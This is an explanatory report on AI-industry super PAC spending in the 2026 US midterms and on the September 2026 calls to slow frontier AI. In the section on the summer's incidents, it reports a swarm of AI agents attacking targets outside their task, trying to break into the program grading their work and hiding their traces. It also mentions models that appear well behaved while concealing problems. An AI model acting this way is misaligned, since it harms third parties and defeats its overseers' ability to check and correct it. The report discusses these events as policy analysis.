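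The restricted money could still help the network indirectly. It can pay for staff and issue advertisements, which sometimes come close to electioneering. In one advertisement, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards, but did not tell them how to vote. Using restricted money for such work also frees the same amount of unrestricted money for elections. A nonprofit of this type must usually keep political activity below half of its spending, so a larger education budget raises the amount it may spend on campaigns.

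Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Under the condition, none of that money could come from Anthropic, but the nonprofit does not disclose its other donors. Among the super PACs' publicly known donors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

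Anthropic's staff also have a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, legally limited to $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, put $65 million into four super PACs, its largest election investment ever. Of this, $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group focused on California. Meta's super PACs supported candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or construction moratoriums. The California group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

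The committees returned $25 million of the money in July and August. Meta described this as part of "adjustments" and did not explain further, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which draws on The New York Times.

Two smaller super PACs campaigned against the industry. Democratic organisers founded one of them, Guardrails Alliance, with support from technology workers. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California, who faced a challenger further to the left.

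Rob Flaherty, who ran Joe Biden's digital strategy, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former spokesman for Bernie Sanders, launched Tomorrow Together in September. They put $4 million into advertisements against four House Republicans in close races: Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Tom Barrett of Michigan. Some advertisements warned that chatbots could groom children, and others linked the four to data centres, job losses and "the end of the world".

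The campaign accused all four of supporting the 2025 ban on state AI laws. That ban was one provision in a budget bill that nearly every House Republican voted for, so supporting it is weak evidence of what any of the four thought of AI. Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy" (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026). Ten days later the group added $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026).

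### Why the advertisements were often about something else

Tomorrow Together was unusual in attacking the AI industry by name. The two large networks often advertised on other subjects, such as immigration or health care. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission ran an advertisement introducing Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology investment that would help to "defeat China", but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

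A super PAC needs its candidate to win and to remember who helped, whether or not voters agree with it about AI. It therefore makes sense to advertise on whichever issues move voters in that district, and in the spring AI was rarely one of them. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI had risen faster in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39.

Leading the Future had another reason to avoid the subject of AI: most people wanted more regulation of it. Public First had public opinion on its side, but in a Republican primary an advertisement about the border was probably still a safer choice than one about AI audits.

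The producers of the advertisements are also hard to identify. Leading the Future's committees paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies that handled everything from production to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that this hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the commission had too few members to rule on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

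### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks opposed each other most directly in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safe Democratic seat in the House. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assembly member who had once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required the largest developers to have a safety plan against disasters that could kill or injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*. Governor Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties. Leading the Future came to support the final law but still opposed Bores,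 largely because he had pushed for the tougher version.

Bores made AI central to his campaign. His plan for Congress, published in February, covered children's safety, privacy, deepfakes, data centres and jobs, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). An early advertisement against him argued that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

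Nearly every count puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at about $8 million. Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because they include different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million, and a later count puts it at about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, added $3.3 million through his own super PAC, which brings the total close to the $18 million that City & State (2026) cites from Politico. On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two.

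He still lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who led by 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third.

Lasher supported AI regulation and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. During the campaign he told Dollars & Sense, for *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, that he was the candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence" and had no backing from the big AI companies. In his victory speech he told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy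 war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The result does not show that voters rejected AI safety rules, since both leading candidates wanted them. It is also poor evidence that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. Lasher was already the favourite and Nadler's chosen successor, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he had once worked for, spent $10 million to support him. Some of the attacks may even have helped Bores. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the many advertisements seem mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

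Nobody can say how Bores would have done without the AI money on either side. He might have finished further back, since he was a little-known assembly member running against a Kennedy, or he might have won a race that drew less attention. Spending of $13 million or more was not enough to elect Public First's preferred candidate, even in a wealthy Democratic district where sympathy for his views was widespread. Leading the Future spent $8 million and got the defeat it wanted, but the winner agreed with Bores about AI.

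### A retreat in the autumn

After the primaries, several large donors pulled back. The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had been pressing the company over its links to the super PAC since the spring, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits them with the reversal.

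Campaign spending slowed too. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal records and race ratings for The Intercept and found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Together they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Public First had begun spending on the general election only a few days before 26 October.

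Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That is plausible for Leading the Future, which still had $34 million and chose not to spend most of it. Public First may have run short of money. Its three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, after the Bores race, and the condition on Anthropic's July donation kept them from using it for campaigns.

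Most of Leading the Future's general-election races were in safe seats. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the group might be trying to gain a few friends in Congress, who can be as useful for stopping a bill as for passing one. Supporting a sure winner is a cheap way to gain such a friend, and it avoids angering whichever party wins the majority.

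The network spent heavily on only one close race, in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's estimate that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, so nearly half went to Graham's race.

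The 5 per cent figure was therefore slightly out of date by election day. By late October, about 31 per cent of Leading the Future's general-election money, or $2.3 million, had gone to Graham's race, the only competitive one it had funded. If the counts are comparable, the network roughly doubled its spending in support of her in the last week and spent little elsewhere.

### How the candidates did

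Most candidates backed by either network won their primaries. By 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, according to CNBC. Of these, 25 had won, two had yet to face voters, and Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and they had won all of them except Bores's.

These records reflect how the networks chose candidates more than what their money achieved. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. Leading the Future did help some newcomers. On the first night of the primaries, all three House candidates it backed in Texas and North Carolina won after it spent at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But one of them, Jessica Steinmann, also had Trump's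 endorsement, which normally helps a candidate far more than that spending in a Republican primary. All three were running in Republican-leaning seats, so the primary was a bigger obstacle than the general election.

Public First won ten of eleven races but spent about two-thirds of its money up to then on the one it lost.

The networks did much worse in competitive seats in November. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concluded that the pro-industry groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the Republicans it backed had done no better.

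Money from the two networks was probably not the main cause of those losses. Democrats won both chambers, and in such a year a Republican in a close seat was likely to lose regardless of who paid for the advertisements. Graham's defeat is slightly stronger evidence that AI money mattered, because South Carolina is normally a safe Republican state and Graham's opponent made data centres an issue. But one Senate race is not enough to separate the effect of AI money from everything else in the campaign.

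### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals range from $44 million to more than $200 million. The lower figures count money spent in federal races, but they cover different dates and different sets of committees.

| Spent | Counted up to | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | End of June | The two networks, in House and Senate races | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | End of the primaries | The two networks, primaries only | Sledge |
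| $59.2 million | 26 October | The same, plus $8.5 million on the general election | The Intercept |
| $79 million | After the election | All AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Bores in a single House race.

The last two rows of the table differ by about $20 million. Larsen's super PAC, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent or promised about $11 million in total, and Leading the Future spent about $2.6 million more after 26 October. Late spending by Public First and other committees could explain the rest. The $79 million figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It excludes state races, so it omits Meta's money for Becerra and Leading the Future's support for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor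 of Florida.

Totals for money raised are larger and less reliable. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that White's tracker showed $107 million raised by AI-focused committees in mid-August. The two networks' own totals add up to more than $200 million. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but its federal filings in July showed a little over $75 million. The larger figure covers affiliated groups that don't have to report their donors, and it may include pledges such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but that includes Anthropic's first $20 million, which the group could not spend on elections.

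White's *Election results*, another page of the tracker, lists $112 million of super PAC money in the general election and $133.8 million in the primaries for the same seats, but both figures include the cryptocurrency industry's spending as well as the AI industry's. The page also confirms that a simple count of wins can exaggerate the committees' success. The crypto and AI committees got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of their money was on the winning side.

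### Did the money keep candidates quiet about AI?

One new member of Congress would have had little influence over national AI rules. White told NPR that the attack on Bores was largely a message to other candidates, and that whichever side won would use its victory as a threat. The $8 million could therefore have been worth spending just to deter other candidates.

Some candidates were not deterred. Within days of Bores's defeat, Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, published an AI platform that went much further than the RAISE Act and included public ownership. When The New Republic asked him about the industry's committees, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate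 and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Sledge observed that by the autumn, general-election candidates were competing to look more supportive of AI safety.

These examples include only candidates who spoke up, and it is much harder to count those who stayed silent. The Democratic offices that asked NOTUS not to call their members critical of AI may have been thinking of the industry's donations. If so, the money led some members to soften what they said but did not stop them from raising the subject.

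Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who led the work on New York's AI law, and did not target Lasher, who had co-sponsored it. A cautious politician might conclude that they can safely vote for AI regulation but not write it. Such deterrence would affect which bills legislators introduce in 2027, and it would not show up in a study of campaign speeches. However, Public First spent at least $13 million defending Bores, so a legislator considering a similar bill could also expect help.

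Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By October, support from the industry may have become a liability. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, had an obvious interest in the result. Few voters learn who paid for an advertisement, so any damage depends on an opponent telling them.

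## September 2026: warnings of catastrophe enter the campaign

In September 2026, AI executives unexpectedly made it politically safer to discuss AI, which some candidates had avoided for fear of the industry's money. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of two rival companies supported him. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX". By the 18th, governors, senators and both nominees for a Senate seat in Michigan had taken positions ranging from setting up a committee to halting frontier research.

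### From the summer's incidents to a resignation

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The incident that worried people most was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of it on 26 August. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of their members for the group and tried to break into the program that graded their work. They also hid their traces, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

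Many people inside the industry were already uneasy. In July, employees of frontier AI companies circulated a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026).

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

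Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the commercial pressure, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

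The resignation was international news by the next morning, when AFP published *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). That day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The figure is a personal estimate, and nobody can reliably calculate this probability. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because it concerns work he runs.

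That same week, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). On Friday 11 September, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, told a town hall that AI was keeping him up at night and that "we need to all hit pause". Amodei's essay came out the next day.

### Amodei's argument for a slowdown

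According to Le Grand Continent, Amodei had argued in January that AI might threaten humanity's survival but that slowing it was essentially impossible, because autocracies would keep developing it without limits. He said he changed his mind partly because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

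The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027, two to eight months after the Congress elected in November was due to take office.

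Amodei thinks the pause that researchers called for in 2023 would have achieved little at the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

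He named four uses for it, which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises:

- Operations: better monitoring of models, more secure isolation while they are tested, and fewer errors in training data and training environments.
- Alignment: better methods of training models to behave.
- Interpretability: the study of what happens inside a model, which might eventually work somewhat like a brain scan.
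- Testing: a wider range of tests, because more capable models are better at appearing well behaved while hiding problems.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but gaining an extra year or two could require a severe slowdown. If the critical level is twelve months away at the current pace, companies would have to progress at half that pace to gain one year, and at a third to gain two. If it is six months away, they would have to slow to a third or a fifth of the current pace. These figures are only illustrative, because Amodei does not say that the internet-wide botnet is the critical level he has in mind. They can still be consistent with his remark that progress "will still seem fast", since halving a pace that has recently doubled returns it to its earlier level.

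His plan has three steps, and each involves governments in a different way.

For the first, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this at once. According to Ball, its evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops, and a contract letting them publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei said his company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators too.

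The second step would be an agreement among companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify the other's compliance.

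Amodei had asked for government action before. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree that takes a day to say hello. Axios reported on his proposals at the time in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he added that companies should deliberately slow down as well.

The least certain part of the argument is whether a year or two of slowdown would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, which also makes it hard to say how long one would take. But Amodei promised only a large reduction in risk, which is easier to believe.

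### Altman, Musk and Trump respond

Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right" on X. He repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. According to Gibson, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering developing AI more slowly. Neither statement committed a company to anything. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was firmer. Le Grand Continent called the measures modest, but said this was the first time an AI company had committed to such measures without waiting for others.

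Trump responded that he was himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", Colvin reported on 18 September.

"Hoax" suggests that someone made the danger up, but the Hugging Face attack was real. METR investigated it from outside OpenAI, and Coxon gave up his career in the industry over risks like these. Trump's own executive order in June accepted that advanced AI raises new national-security concerns. There are still reasonable grounds for doubting the warnings. The attack did little damage, Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is a worry rather than a calculation, and a company that sells AI may benefit when people believe it is immensely powerful.

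The administration also did more than Trump's remarks suggested it would. The accord of 29 September relied on companies to run their own safeguards but included outside audits. This is close to Amodei's first step, except that no law requires it.

### What politicians proposed

Only one of the proposals that Colvin describes took legal effect that week.

| Politician | Date in September | Proposal | Form |
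|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed, Democratic nominee for the Senate, Michigan | 11th | Halt frontier research; create a new regulatory agency | Campaign speech |
| Jon Ossoff, Democratic senator, Georgia | 12th–13th | Inspectors in AI laboratories; legislation; a treaty | Campaign speech |
| Mike Rogers, Republican nominee for the Senate, Michigan | 14th | Slow development while the government catches up | Post on X |
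| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor, Pennsylvania | 17th | Federal rules requiring independent oversight and more transparency | Speech |
| Gavin Newsom, Democratic governor, California | 18th | Faster implementation of a state AI law | Executive order |
| Mark Kelly, Democratic senator, Arizona | By the 18th | A fund, paid for by AI companies, for workers affected by AI | Promised bill |
| Ruben Gallego, Democratic senator, Arizona | By the 18th | A Senate select committee on AI | Request to Senate leaders |

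Newsom's order speeds up a law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches", which let a developer shut its systems down. A kill switch would help against a misbehaving swarm of agents only if the developer noticed the swarm in time, which is not guaranteed when agents hide their traces. A switch at the company also may not stop software that has already spread to other people's computers. Newsom said California would do what it could but "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job".

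Shapiro could also point to an executive order he had signed earlier. It governs how Pennsylvania's own government uses generative AI, so it does little about the danger of a company losing control of a model. He looked to Washington and other countries to address that danger.

Ossoff, who was seeking re-election in a state that Trump had won, came closest to Amodei's plan. His inspectors would do much the same work as Amodei's evaluators, and his treaty corresponds to the plan's third step. The main difference is that he wanted the government to send the inspectors. He also wanted to prepare the country for bioterrorism. A president could start some of this quickly, but Trump's June order made review of new models voluntary, so permanent inspectors would probably need a new law. A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

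Gallego's request seems the mildest, though he called AI "a true existential threat". Republican leaders controlled the Senate and could refuse it. Select committees usually investigate and hold hearings rather than write laws, so even if the leaders had agreed, the request would have produced information first and rules much later. Kelly's fund would help workers who had lost their jobs to AI, but it would not address catastrophic risk.

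#### The two candidates in Michigan

Unusually, both major-party nominees in Michigan's close Senate race wanted to slow AI development in some way. Rogers wanted a slowdown to give the government time to "catch up" and impose tougher safeguards. That put him at odds with the president, a fellow Republican, who was saying that he was the only guardrail AI needed. Rogers did not say in the post how much slower development should be, who would enforce the slowdown or when it should end.

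El-Sayed wanted to halt frontier research altogether, whereas Amodei wanted companies to continue more slowly. El-Sayed also wanted to prohibit anyone from using AI to refuse patients treatment, to decide whom to hire or dismiss, or to fire weapons. The weapons ban partly overlaps with Amodei's June essay, which, according to Axios, proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

El-Sayed also proposed turning AI companies into public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. This would probably change less than it sounds, since Anthropic already is one and Coxon had still accused it of racing. The halt and the new agency would restrict companies far more, and both would need an act of Congress.

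Michigan voters who feared an AI catastrophe could therefore choose between a detailed programme that was unlikely to pass and a vaguer one that might win some Republican votes. Voters who opposed any slowdown had no major-party candidate to support.

### Why likely presidential candidates said more

Potential 2028 presidential candidates such as Newsom, Shapiro, Kelly and Ossoff were much quicker to speak about catastrophe than most House candidates. Colvin found the issue less potent in many local races, where some feared spending like that Alex Bores had faced in his House primary. Several million dollars of hostile advertising can transform a House race but would be a small sum in a presidential campaign.

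The two groups also need to win over different voters. Democrats choose their party's presidential nominee, and Pew's surveys show that they had become more worried about AI while Republicans had become less worried. A House candidate in a close district needs some Republicans and independents too. Data centres are a safer subject for that candidate, since most supporters of both parties opposed having one nearby.

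A governor can sign an order and a senator can introduce a bill, which gives reporters something to write about, while a challenger for a House seat can only make promises. Someone running in 2028 also has less to lose from an early warning. If AI agents cause a disaster in 2027, the candidate will look far-sighted, and if there is no disaster, few voters are likely to hold the warning against the candidate.

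These explanations fit Newsom and Kelly better than Ossoff, who had a difficult election seven weeks away, and they do not explain El-Sayed or Rogers at all. In Michigan, the fear of super PACs may have mattered less because both nominees wanted a slowdown, so the industry could not punish one without helping the other.

The evidence that House candidates were silent on AI is also thin. It is mainly a reporter's impression from mid-September, and later that month Tomorrow Together's advertisements brought AI into four House races.

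### Data centres in New York's 17th district

Cait Conley's campaign in New York's 17th district, one of the most competitive in the country, is the best example of a more cautious approach. Conley, the Democratic candidate, held a rally there on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. The audience cheered when she vowed to ban data centres, but according to Colvin, nobody directly mentioned AI or its risks.

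One member of the House cannot ban data centres, and Governor Hochul had already paused state environmental permits for large ones in New York. The promise mainly showed voters whose side Conley was on, and it let her appeal to people worried about electricity bills, noise or AI without saying which of them she agreed with.

Bores told Colvin that data centres cause such a backlash partly because of their local effects, but also because "it is the first time that AI is meeting democracy", so people were channelling "all of their concerns" about AI into the fight against data centres. Amodei had written something similar in June, calling the opposition "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios. Both men had a reason to like this theory. Bores had just founded a group to influence the Democrats' AI policy, and Anthropic needs data centres, so it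 would suit the company if people's real objection were to something else.

The claim about democracy is largely right. A resident can speak at a zoning hearing, vote out a county commissioner or sign a petition for a ballot measure. No such procedure exists when a company trains or releases a model. Elected legislators had passed AI laws before 2026, so data centres were not the first AI issue to go through democratic politics, but they were probably the first in which most people could take part.

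It is much less clear that opponents of data centres are worried about AI itself. The reasons they gave Gallup were mostly practical, and in Annenberg's surveys opposition grew while people's expectations of AI did not change significantly.

Bores could answer that the fear was there all along, but people had no way to express it until a developer arrived in their town. Opposition would then rise while fear stayed level, as Annenberg observed. People may also give a practical reason because it sounds more respectable at a council meeting. He would have more trouble explaining why frequent users of AI, who were more hopeful about it, opposed a nearby data centre as much as everyone else.

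Both surveys ended before September, so they cannot show whether the warnings of catastrophe increased opposition to data centres. On the evidence up to July, Bores was right that data centres gave people a say, but probably wrong that people used it mainly to express concerns about AI. Conley's approach made sense either way, because a promise to ban data centres appeals both to voters worried about AI and to those who oppose data centres for other reasons.

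### Objections to new rules and a slowdown

#### That existing law is enough

The government had already shown that it could do a lot without a new law. In June it made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Breaking into someone else's computers is already a crime. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has pointed out that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). If companies expected to pay for every attack by their AI agents, they might slow down without anyone ordering them to.

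Others reply that these powers mostly come too late or are too crude. Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for, but no fine compensates for mass deaths, and once a disaster is big enough to ruin a company, a larger one would add little to its losses. Criminal law usually requires that a person intended the act, and in the Hugging Face case nobody had asked the agents to attack. The June shutdown relied on export controls, so a company able to check its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans.

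None of these powers clearly lets the government examine a model during training, which is when Amodei wanted evaluators involved. Khan's point does show that regulators can start without waiting for Congress. Karpf cites it to argue against letting the industry shape its own rules, not against having rules.

#### That the companies would gain

Karpf argues that Anthropic had the most to gain from slowing the AI race because by September it was winning. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Requiring every company to do the testing that Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. An agreement among companies to limit progress could also preserve their current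 ranking and save them the expense of competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to work there. Bank supervisors have authority because the law places them inside banks. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

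This is a strong argument against letting the companies design the rules, but it does not show that their warnings are false. Coxon had left the industry, so he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was bad publicity for the company. Amodei's essay also meets part of Karpf's complaint, since he asks governments to require other companies to have evaluators. However, Amodei lists among the advantages of coordination that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics suspect.

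Some of the politicians' proposals avoid the problem because they would not require companies to negotiate with each other or choose who checks them. Ossoff's inspectors would answer to the government, and El-Sayed's agency could set limits itself.

#### That China would gain

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued in August against any new regulator because it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. He mocked the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected long queues of models waiting for approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei himself had thought in January that this problem made slowing down impossible. The objection is strongest for anyone who believes his warnings, because if AI is about to become as powerful as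 he says, the country with the best models will gain an enormous military and economic advantage.

Amodei proposes slowing down by no more than the American lead allows while trying to reach an agreement with Beijing. He argues that evaluators can start work without China and that careful coordination would not give up the lead. If the lead is shorter than the year or two of delay he wants, the United States must accept a shorter delay, lose the lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

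Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years that safety requires, and reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In November, Amodei still rejected a pause, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

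China has reasons to negotiate, since a botnet that took over the entire internet would damage its economy too. But an agreement would help only if each side could check what the other was doing, and training a model is easier to hide than testing a missile. Of the politicians making proposals, Ossoff takes this difficulty most seriously with his treaty. El-Sayed's call for everyone to "hit pause" is the most vulnerable to it, because a halt imposed by Congress would bind American laboratories whether or not Chinese ones stopped.

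## What candidates said about data centres in the general election

In September, while a few candidates argued about slowing frontier AI, hundreds were campaigning on data centres. The Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, found 717 campaigns, for offices from the US Senate to city councils, that had advertised about data centres on Meta's and Google's platforms. Of these, 636 criticised data centres or wanted more regulation of them and only 10 defended them, according to *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The article's party figures (342 Democrats, 236 Republicans and 58 others) also add up to 636, so they probably describe the critics, which would make more than a third of the critics Republicans.

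### From a welcome to a ban

The critics wanted very different things. The table runs from the mildest position to the strictest.

| Position | What a developer would face | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome construction | Few new conditions | President Trump |
| Make developers pay | Charges for the power plants and lines they need | Senator Jon Husted (Republican, Ohio); Byron Donalds (Republican, Florida governor) |
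| End tax breaks | Sales tax on servers and other equipment | James Talarico (Democrat, Texas Senate); Representative Marcy Kaptur (Democrat, Ohio) |
| Require local consent | Approval from the town or county | Representative Steve Scalise (Republican, Louisiana) |
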